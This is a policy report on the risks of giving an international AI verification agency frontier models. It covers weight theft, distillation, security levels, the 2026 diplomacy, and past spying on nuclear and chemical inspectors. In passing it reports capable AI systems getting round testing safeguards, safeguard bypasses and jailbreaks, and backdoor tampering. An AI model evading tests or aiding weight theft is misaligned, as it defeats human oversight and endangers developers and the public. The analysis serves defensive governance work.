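# The risks of giving an international AI verification body frontier models

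## What would inspectors use a frontier model for, and what would they hold?

Arms control treaties often rely on a body to check compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and accounts for their uranium and plutonium, so that a state cannot secretly divert the material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and has overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles under the treaty banning chemical weapons. Some governments and researchers think an agreement to limit or test advanced artificial intelligence would need a similar body, which this report calls "the agency". No such body existed in early December 2026.

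An AI inspector may need a working frontier model, which is what the agreement restricts, whereas an IAEA inspector can do the job without owning a warhead. Most of the difficulty comes from this need.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines the term similarly and adds that such models are general-purpose. Because AI keeps improving, an agency that received the best model one year would probably not hold a frontier model the next.

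A model's value lies in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Training a model costs far more than copying its weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner, and Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* adds that a provider cannot recall weights once they have left its control.

The UN board defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. The claims being checked might concern a training run, the result of a safety test, the number of chips in a data centre or the uses of a model after release. The board lists four means of checking them: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that provides evidence of what a developer has done with it, and protection for whistleblowers. Much of this needs no AI model, since inspectors can count chips and meter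 electricity with ordinary instruments.

How much the agency needs a model depends on what the agreement forbids. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement under which the United States, China and their partners would cap the size of training runs and limit dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. The size of a training run depends largely on computing power, which leaves physical traces. A ban on particular capabilities would be harder to check, because a capability shows only when someone tests the model.

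### Two roles for a model

An *inspected model* is one that the agency receives in order to test it. Suppose that states forbid the release of any model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. A related ban has been raised at the UN Security Council, where Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, said in September that all countries could support a ban on using AI to develop such weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). When a developer declared a new model, inspectors would give it a few hundred problems that specialists had written beforehand, grade the answers and compare the score with the agreed limit. They would want a version without the filters that make the model refuse, because a model that refuses may still have the knowledge. They would also have to establish that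 the model they received is the one that the developer runs.

An *analysis model* is one the agency uses to read records, write tests or examine other models. For example, the agreement might require developers to declare every large training run. The UN board describes such a scheme, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that supply computing power confirm the notice before granting access. To check for undeclared runs, inspectors would collect a year of job schedules, power readings, network traffic records and engineers' notes from a data centre.

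Suppose a data centre has 100,000 AI chips, which provide 876 million chip-hours a year. A secret run on 5,000 chips for 60 days would use 7.2 million chip-hours, or 0.8 per cent of the total, and a developer who wanted to hide it would split it into small jobs with harmless labels. No team of people will read the centre's job records line by line. A capable model might, and it could give a human inspector a short list of unexplained jobs to ask the operator about.

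The two roles put different things at risk. The owner of an inspected model worries about losing the model itself. With an analysis model, the records that inspectors feed into it may be more sensitive, because a year of records from a data centre contains a lot of information unrelated to compliance. The analysis model's country of origin also matters. An agency might end up reading Chinese records with an American model, or American records with a Chinese one, and both governments would probably be uneasy about that.

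In practice, an analysis model and the model being inspected can be in the same room. The analysis model can write test questions for the inspected model, or question it for longer than any human tester could.

### Five arrangements

The agency could obtain its models, or do without them, in five ways. It need not choose the same one for both roles.

With *no AI model*, inspectors rely on interviews, documents, meters and conventional software. With an *open-weight model*, they run a model whose developer has published the weights, so nobody needs to steal it. With *query access*, the agency sends questions to a model hosted by a developer or a state and never holds the weights. Under *joint custody*, the weights are kept in a sealed facility, where the model runs only when several parties consent and no party can copy the weights alone. With its *own copy*, the agency stores the weights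 and runs the model on its own machines.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | Who sees the agency's questions | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | The agency has none | There are none to see | There is nothing to switch off |
| Open-weight model | Anyone who downloads them | The agency alone, if it uses its own machines | The agency alone; the publisher cannot recall the weights |
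| Query access | The host | The agency and, ordinarily, the host | The host, or a government with power over the host |
| Joint custody | The sealed facility; no party can take them out alone | Depends on the design; the parties settle beforehand what may leave the facility | Any party whose consent the design requires |
| Own copy | The agency, besides the developer | The agency alone | The agency alone |

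The entry on who can switch off a hosted model describes a risk that has already materialized. According to Biometric Update, a US government directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. An international agency with ordinary query access to either model would have lost it for the same period, even during an inspection, because of one member state's decision.

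Joint custody only partly avoids this problem, because a party can also stop the work by withholding its consent. The closest thing to joint custody in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief is the neutral data centre, which the parties would jointly build and physically secure. The board also describes confidential computing, a related but more modest approach that recent chips already support. The developer and evaluator first review a piece of code together. The developer then supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the test questions, and the chip runs the code on both. Each side learns the final result and nothing else about the other's input.

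The board cautions that this confidentiality is unlikely to hold against every state-level attacker, and the parties here are states. More ambitious hardware might do better, but expert estimates of what it would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. These estimates vary too widely to plan an agency around such hardware yet.

### How far inspectors can see into a model

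Evaluators sort access by how much of a model's workings it exposes. With *black-box* access, inspectors send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer does. With *white-box* access, they can read the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes. They can also change the weights, for instance by training the model a little further to see whether a suppressed ability comes back.

*Grey-box* access falls between black-box and white-box access, and people use the term loosely. It might include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, its unedited reasoning, a version without safety filters, or permission to train the model further through the host's service.

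These levels do not correspond one-to-one with the five arrangements. An agency with its own copy of a model has white-box access to it, and an open-weight model offers the same, though only for that model. Query access usually means black-box access, but a host can add grey-box features. The host could also run the inspectors' own code on the weights and return the results, which would let them do white-box work without possessing the model. An agency's need for white-box access therefore does not establish that it needs to hold the model.

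White-box access also reveals less at present than the term implies. The UN board judges that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is not yet good enough to reliably verify a system's inner workings to other parties.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

The most direct call for an agency came on 21 September 2026, when Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) starts from recent cases in which capable systems got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The Hindustan Times (2026) reported that twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa.

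The signatories want developers to accept mandatory tests before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask the members of the United Nations to look into founding a new body, which would write standards, make verification possible and convene governments whenever AI capabilities passed agreed limits. The statement is not binding and does not create any institution. Later negotiations would have to settle how much access is enough and whether it would ever include the weights.

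The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the list, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that Japan and India were missing too. Support has grown since. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting on 28 October, and experts from interested states are to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). By the second half of November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

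BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, have endorsed a separate "Paris call" and committed to permit some independent testing of their models. Google and Meta have not, and neither have the American and Chinese governments. An agency might therefore be able to test some American models with their developers' consent. The episode in June suggests how much that consent would matter if Washington objected.

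The United States and China have been talking to each other instead. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

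Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not mention inspectors, and such a promise would be very hard to inspect. The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Sharing advice on how to test models is a much smaller step than letting a third party test them.

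*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines what the two countries could verify and how to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check. It draws on earlier cooperation between them and groups the methods into three complementary approaches, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Shih, Song and colleagues add that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry.

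The United Nations' AI bodies so far serve as places for discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to assess evidence and build agreement across countries (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

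Gill had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and noted that Guterres leaves office in December. The General Assembly will discuss the subject in an informal plenary on 15 December, and the Global Dialogue meets again in May 2027.

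None of these initiatives creates an agency that holds models, or settles whether one should. Holding them would create several risks. Thieves could steal the weights from the agency, or reproduce part of a model by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Member states could spy on the inspectors or plant spies among them. An inspection also yields collateral information, which is anything it reveals beyond the answer to the compliance question, and an analysis model that has read one state's files could leak some of it to another state. Engineers can try to prevent this with an information barrier, a device or procedure that examines secret material and releases only an agreed answer such as yes or no. The inspectors' own tests might do damage outside the laboratory. Finally, an international body with its own frontier models would have power that few outsiders could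 check.

Weaker access for the verifier also carries a risk, because it could lower the detection probability, the chance that the agency discovers a violation that has taken place. If that probability falls far enough, a state could break the agreement with little fear of discovery, and the inspections would falsely reassure the other parties.

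## How could a model be stolen from the agency?

An agency that held frontier models would have something many governments and companies want. The weights are the obvious target, but a thief could also benefit from a test version without safeguards, the model's recorded answers, or documents about how the developer trained it. Some of these are much easier to carry out of a building than others.

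### What a thief would gain

A thief would run the copied weights on private machines, where the developer cannot see what people ask of the model. Developers rely on seeing this to detect misuse. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused its Claude models, after discovering use that could support the development of biological weapons. It found this partly because the models run on a system it oversees. The thief could also train the copy further, or study its internals for ways around the safeguards of the original, which the developer's customers would still be using.

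The developer might never learn of the theft, because copying the weights leaves the original file unchanged. SecurityWeek pointed out that an advanced attacker could get in, take the weights and leave without anyone noticing.

The test version without refusals adds little for a thief who has the weights, because people can already remove the refusals from a model once they have its weights. It is far more useful to a thief who steals only a login, because an inspector's login might give access to a model that will help with a weapon, which the customer version refuses to do.

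A thief could use the recorded answers for distillation, which means training another model on them, but this takes a very large number of answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes attackers who query a model millions of times for this purpose. The new model acquires some of the original's skills for much less than they cost to develop.

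Knowledge of training methods is the hardest of these things to protect. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded machines, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it, and identifies 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain it. Inspectors with deep access to a model would probably see much of this knowledge, because testing a model well requires knowing how the developer built it. The knowledge may also stay useful for longer than the weights, because a rival can apply it to the next model.

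### Which access exposes what

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to match each kind of access with the losses it could cause. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, including AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier developers.

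The risks can be sorted into seven categories. *Model theft* means copying the weights or distilling the model. *Capability reconstruction* means learning enough about a developer's methods to build something similar. *Model manipulation* means tampering with the model, for example by planting a hidden backdoor, while a *jailbreak* gets past the safeguards without changing the model. The other three can help a thief whatever the target: accidental exposure by staff, stolen logins, and evaluator access that stays open after the work has ended. Weaponisation is listed separately, as a possible result of the others.

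Hurel and colleagues then rate each combination of access and risk. "High" means the access is a main mechanism of the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings therefore do not estimate how likely a theft is. The ratings most directly relevant to theft are as follows.

| Evaluator's access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Accidental exposure | Stolen login |
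|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Only the ability to read a model's internals is rated high for model theft. Queries are rated medium because a model's outputs can be used to train a copy, a process called distillation. An agency that gave up its own copy of a model and relied on query access would therefore reduce the risk of theft without eliminating it. The high rating for exposure of evaluation results also matters, because the agency would accumulate results from every developer it inspected. A thief could use them to learn which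 models have dangerous abilities and which safeguards fail.

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, because it lets an intruder tamper with the model directly. This is more a risk of sabotage than of theft. An agency could limit this risk by changing only a copy of the model and deleting that copy afterwards.

The study's ratings are based on the judgement of workshop participants, along with published research and reported incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and open to revision. Some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which has a commercial interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project, although the paper carries the usual disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the company's.

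The study's most important limit for an international agency is that it considers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. A developer that hires an evaluator can require confidentiality and deletion in the contract, and can switch firms if it is unhappy. An agency under a treaty might have a right of access that the developer never wanted to give, and some of its staff would come from rival states. The history of the IAEA and the OPCW suggests that spies would take an interest in it too. I expect a version of the matrix written for such an agency would contain more high ratings, though nobody seems to have produced one.

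### What outsiders have taken so far

Meta's experience in February 2023 is probably the closest example of what an agency would face. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta gave LLaMA, a model then under development, to approved outside researchers, and that the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. They class this as accidental exposure caused by human and technical errors and weak protection.

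Few leaks or thefts of model weights are publicly known. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Two years later, Hurel and colleagues illustrated model theft with OpenAI's statement that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have distilled its models, rather than with a case of stolen weights. This is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because companies disclose few incidents and a victim may not notice one.

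Outsiders have used a restricted model without taking its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give a limited group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since.

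Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group also used information from an earlier leak elsewhere. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Despite the word "leaked" in the headline, the article describes people using the model, and neither report mentions a theft of weights.

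That difference greatly affects what Anthropic could do next, because a developer can close an account or shut down a server but can do nothing about a copied file. The case is still discouraging for an agency with query access. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed thought that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that this made a breach nearly inevitable. An agency's staff and contractors would add to the number of people with access.

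The American government's main public complaint in 2026 has been about distillation. In April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, Axios reported. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

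According to the warning, the six companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly spread the requests over many accounts and resellers to avoid detection. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

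This is one government's accusation against its main rival's industry, and some of its details are hard to reconcile. For example, the warning dates DeepSeek's activity to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek used. The basic point that people can copy a model's abilities through ordinary accounts does not depend on every detail, though.

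A rival that can distil a model through customer accounts has less reason to steal from the agency. An ordinary inspection would also produce little material. If inspectors put 500 problems to a model 20 times each, and the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, the test would yield 20 million tokens, or 2 per cent of a billion. The agency's records would be more attractive if the developer had not yet released the model, because no customer could query it, or if the tests recorded the model's unedited reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI list extracting such reasoning among the advanced tactics in distillation campaigns. An analysis model that worked through data-centre records every day would also produce far more text than a test.

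The recommended defences could hinder inspectors. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that providers should treat as suspicious, including round-the-clock use without idle periods and new accounts that quickly reach maximum usage. An automated inspection could show the same signs. The provider may then shorten the model's reasoning, vary its answers or quietly switch the inspectors to a weaker model.

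Any of these measures would spoil a test, and the inspectors might not know. The agency would need accounts that the provider had exempted from them, and a way to confirm that the exemption was working. Such accounts would be especially valuable to a thief.

### How close developers are to stopping a state

In a 2024 report, Nevo and colleagues proposed five security levels for developers. Each level is meant to protect the weights against a more capable class of attacker, from opportunistic criminals up to a government's best-resourced operations. The report identifies about 38 distinct routes to the weights, and leaving just one open is usually enough for an organisation to lose its model. Probably only a state could use about a dozen of them, so a developer that has stopped every criminal gang could still be exposed to a foreign intelligence service.

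The top level, Security Level 5, matters most for an international agency because states would be its most capable attackers. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and that it might take around five years to develop and put in place the necessary measures. They presented the levels as a guide for setting priorities, not as a formal standard.

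The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first standard for the top level, defined as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions, whose expertise may be years ahead of public knowledge. The standard contains 43 controls and is meant to achieve protection against states by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, because these need years of planning.

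The standard comes from the Security Level 5 Task Force (2026), whose stated mission is to give frontier developers the option of reaching the top level "in the coming years" and of activating it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* counts more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers. Such a group would hardly be working to create this option if the developers already had it, so it seems safe to conclude that the leading developers have not reached Security Level 5, though these documents do not show how far each one has got. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues directly that developers' security does not match the capabilities of their most advanced internal models.

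An agency could design its building and recruit its staff to meet the standard from the start, while a developer has to fit new controls around thousands of engineers and a business that serves customers over the internet. Inspectors only need to run tests, so they could work on an isolated network. But a new international body would start without an experienced security team, and it would have to choose guards acceptable to governments that distrust one another.

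### Adding one more holder

Suppose a developer and two cloud companies hold copies of a model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. If the risks are independent, the chance that no copy is stolen that year is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7 per cent, which leaves a 14.3 per cent chance of at least one theft.

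Now the agency receives a copy, with a 10 per cent chance of losing it. The chance that all four keep the model safe is 0.857 × 0.90, or 77.2 per cent, so the chance of a loss rises to 22.8 per cent. A more secure agency, with a 2 per cent chance of losing its copy, would raise the total only to 16.0 per cent.

A state that wants the model needs only one copy, so it will compare the four sites and put its effort into the easiest. The calculation above leaves this out because it treats break-ins at different sites as independent. If the state can make one serious attempt a year, its chance of success is 5 per cent before the agency gets a copy and 10 per cent afterwards. Both figures are lower than the totals above, but giving the agency a copy doubles the risk, and the good security at the other three sites no longer helps much.

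The sites may also share a weakness, such as a flaw in software they all use. If the four individual figures are right, the chance of at least one loss is between 10 per cent, the figure for the worst site, and 25 per cent, the sum of all four. These figures can also change. When developers improve their defences, attackers turn to those who have not, so an agency with a 10 per cent risk one year could have a much higher risk the next.

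An agency that inspected the whole industry would create a further problem, because it would hold several developers' models at once. Suppose five developers each lend the agency one model, and a successful break-in takes all five. If the chance of a break-in is 10 per cent a year, the average loss is half a model a year, the same as if the models were kept at five separate sites that each ran a 10 per cent risk. But the single agency would lose all five models in the same year once every ten years on average, compared with once every 100,000 years for five independent sites.

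Each model the agency receives also makes it a more valuable target. A government might not spend a hundred million dollars to steal one model it could roughly match in a year, but it might well spend that much to steal all the leading models and the test results comparing them. Each developer would then face a higher risk of theft because its competitors' models were held at the same site, and it would not control that site's security.

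The agency could avoid much of this risk by testing models one at a time and deleting each before the next arrived, or by using separate facilities with separate staff and keys. Deletion would be hard to prove, and separate facilities would cost more. A permanent library of frontier models would make it easier to compare this year's models with last year's, but I doubt that would justify keeping one.

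### Slowing the way out

Weights are large, so a slow connection makes them hard to steal quickly. Nevo and colleagues recommend physical limits on the bandwidth between the machines that hold weights and the outside world. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 1,000 gigabytes. If the only connection out of the facility can carry one gigabyte a day, copying out the whole model would take 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months. By then, newer models would probably have overtaken it, and the guards would have had plenty of time to notice the theft.

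A thief could shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. At half a byte per parameter, it would take 500 days, and the stolen model would be somewhat less accurate. An intruder who could run programs inside the facility might get a model out faster by first distilling the original into a smaller one. A copy with 10 billion parameters at one byte each would take ten days to transfer but would have only part of the original's ability.

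The limit does little to protect text. If a token takes about four bytes, one gigabyte a day is 250 million tokens, so a billion tokens of answers could leave in four days. A ten-page document explaining an important training method could leave in a few seconds. An inspector could also remember the method and walk out with it. The limit does not stop anyone from carrying out a disk, and it fails if an insider can change the setting or connect a second cable.

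A gigabyte a day is more than the test described above needs, since its 20 million tokens come to about 80 megabytes of text. If the agency allowed only that much out each day, copying out the full weights would take 34 years, and copying out a billion tokens would take 50 days. An agency could go further and release only scores, which need almost no bandwidth, but inspectors would then have to do their detailed reading inside the facility.

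Hurel and colleagues suggest screening staff, recording every session, requiring hardware security keys, and making logins expire automatically when the work ends. They also recommend secure enclaves, which protect a model while it runs, and environments from which evaluators cannot export anything. Nevo and colleagues advise developers to keep weights on fewer systems, give fewer people access to them, and hire outside specialists to attack their defences. Giving the agency a copy would go against the first of these recommendations, because it would put the weights on more systems.

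Most of the technical controls in the RUSI study are the developer's responsibility, which makes sense when the developer owns the machines. Under an international agreement, the parties would have to decide who sets the bandwidth limit and who can check it. The developer's home government might insist on controlling the equipment, and other governments might then suspect that the equipment interfered with the inspection.

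### How much of this risk is new

Developers are already targets, and a capable state might steal a model from them without attacking the agency. The worse the developers' security is, the less the agency adds to the overall risk of theft. For example, if each of the three original holders had a 50 per cent chance of losing the model in a year, the chance of at least one loss would already be 87.5 per cent, and a fourth holder with a 10 per cent chance would raise it only to 88.8 per cent.

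This defence of the agency is uncomfortable, though, and may not last. If developers come close to Security Level 5 around 2028 or 2029, a less secure agency would become the obvious target. The agency would have to improve its security at least as fast as developers did, on a budget that its member states controlled.

A stolen model also loses value as other developers catch up. According to CBS News, Moonshot AI claims that its open-weight Kimi K3 performs at the frontier in some categories, but concedes that it trails the best American models overall. Once a published model can do what the stolen one does, the thief gains very little from the theft. But inspectors are most useful just before a model's release, when its lead is greatest. Time also does less to reduce the danger from a model that can help build weapons. Such a model remains useful to a terrorist group after better ones exist,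 as long as it works and nothing comparable is freely available.

A single agency might reduce the number of copies of a model's weights. If ten governments each insisted on testing the model at their own institute, ten more institutes would hold the weights, whereas a shared inspectorate would add only one holder. It would reduce the number only if the governments would otherwise get the weights, and the United States and China have shown no sign of giving weights to each other's institutes.

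The form of access matters more than any of these considerations. With query access, the agency holds no weights that could be stolen. A thief could still steal an inspector's login, as the Mythos Preview case suggests, or take the agency's stored answers and test results. The host could disable the login once it noticed the theft. Joint custody prevents one dishonest inspector, or one government acting alone through the agreed controls, from removing the weights. But it also puts the weights at another site, and a state hosting that site might try to defeat the hardware protections.

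Using an open-weight model removes the risk of theft, but the model may lag behind the ones under inspection. None of these arrangements does much to stop inspectors from remembering what a developer's engineers explained to them. The weights are hardest to protect when the agency holds its own copy. A host can run the inspectors' code on the weights and return the results, so the agency should receive a copy only after showing that a particular test cannot be done any other way.

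## Were earlier inspection agencies spied on, or used for spying?

Governments have both spied on inspection agencies and used them for spying. Russian officers tried to break into the OPCW's network, and American officials reportedly listened to the IAEA director's phone calls. In Iraq, American intelligence agencies reportedly hid antennas in UN inspectors' equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi army. Far more thieves could use a frontier model than could use the reports, letters and chemical samples that the inspection agencies held.

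### Agencies as targets

The attempt on the OPCW is the best documented of these cases. On 10 April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. Three days later, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, they parked a rented car at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. The boot contained equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wifi and intercepting its users' login details, with an antenna hidden under a jacket. The equipment was running when Dutch military intelligence stepped in, and the four men left the country under escort the same day.

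The Dutch say they acted in time to prevent a break-in. Their evidence is unusually good because the team left its equipment behind. One officer had a receipt for a taxi from a street behind a GRU barracks to the airport. The team had also bought train tickets to Switzerland, and one laptop showed research into a laboratory at Spiez that works for the OPCW. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* adds that the laboratory was analysing chemical agents, including one that British authorities connected to the poisoning of a former GRU officer. The OPCW was also investigating the poisoning, but Dutch officials said it was not clear that the operation was linked to it, according to the Oman Observer's *Dutch ‘thwart’ Russian cyber attack on OPCW*.

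The Netherlands did not immediately prosecute the men because it considered the operation a military rather than a police matter, according to The Star's *Four men believed to have spied on MH 17 caught* (2018). It made the case public in October, when the United States announced charges against seven GRU officers, including these four. The charges are only accusations, and a Russian spokeswoman called the allegations "big fantasies", DutchNews.nl (2018) reported.

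The American charges also describe how such teams work. The GRU allegedly sent officers abroad when remote hacking had failed to capture a login, or when the login it captured gave too little access. In 2016, two of the four allegedly broke into a hotel's wifi in Lausanne during an anti-doping conference and got into a senior Canadian official's laptop. Colleagues then used the official's login to enter the organisation's network in Canada. AI inspectors would also stay in hotels, so guarding the headquarters well would not be enough to protect a restricted model if an inspector's laptop could open it.

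The GRU allegedly published the athletes' medical records it had stolen, after altering some of them. A thief could also alter and publish the results of a model test. To show that a published result was false, the agency might have to release the real one, which it had promised the developer it would keep secret.

The host country's intelligence service protected the OPCW, with help from a foreign partner. An AI agency would need a host equally good at catching spies, but such a host would also be well placed to spy on the agency.

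The IAEA's loss in November 2012 was smaller and more embarrassing. A group calling itself Parastoo posted contact details for more than 100 experts who worked with the agency, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012). The group wanted the experts to sign a petition calling for an investigation of Israel's nuclear programme. An IAEA spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2012) that the information came from an old server the agency had shut down some time before. Nobody had wiped the server, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012).

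Parastoo later claimed to have more data. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation researcher, thought the data concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy and not confidential inspections, according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*. The theft is therefore weak evidence of how well the IAEA protected its most sensitive files, but it shows that an agency can lose data from a machine it no longer uses. For an AI agency, losing a forgotten disk with a model's weights on it would be much worse than losing an old list of email addresses.

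The reported American interception targeted Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA. Linzer (2004), in *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped*, cited three US officials who said that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepts of his calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for material that might help to remove him. Arms Control Wonk's *Wiretapping ElBaradei* quotes a passage from the same story saying that officials who had read the intercepts found no evidence of wrongdoing.

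The story rests on anonymous officials, although they were describing their own government's conduct. The plan seems to have failed. According to Dawn, a European diplomat told reporters that the report only strengthened ElBaradei. Nobody stood against him for a third term, according to the Arms Control Today headline *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term*. The episode suggests that spies may want leverage over an agency's staff as well as access to its secrets. An AI agency's director, who might have to declare a leading developer in breach, could attract the same interest.

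### The inspectors in Iraq as cover

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq did so, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had few technical resources of its own and relied on governments to lend it people and equipment. The United States used that dependence to run two eavesdropping operations.

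UNSCOM's leaders knew about one of the spying operations. Iraq was hiding weapons from UNSCOM, so inspectors installed commercial radio scanners to listen to the units doing the hiding. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that the United States used the scanners to monitor the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces, on and off, for nearly three years.

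The same forces guarded the president, so the recordings revealed much more than the location of weapons. *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* (Arms Control Today) reports that Washington gave the parts relevant to disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that this material helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspections. They may have been right, but that would have done little to reassure Iraq.

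The other operation gathered intelligence unrelated to weapons inspections. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and until 1996 its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. That March, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Gellman's sources said that the CIA told Duelfer about the operation so that UNSCOM's headquarters staff would not interfere, but did not tell Butler or his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus. Duelfer did not return the newspaper's calls.

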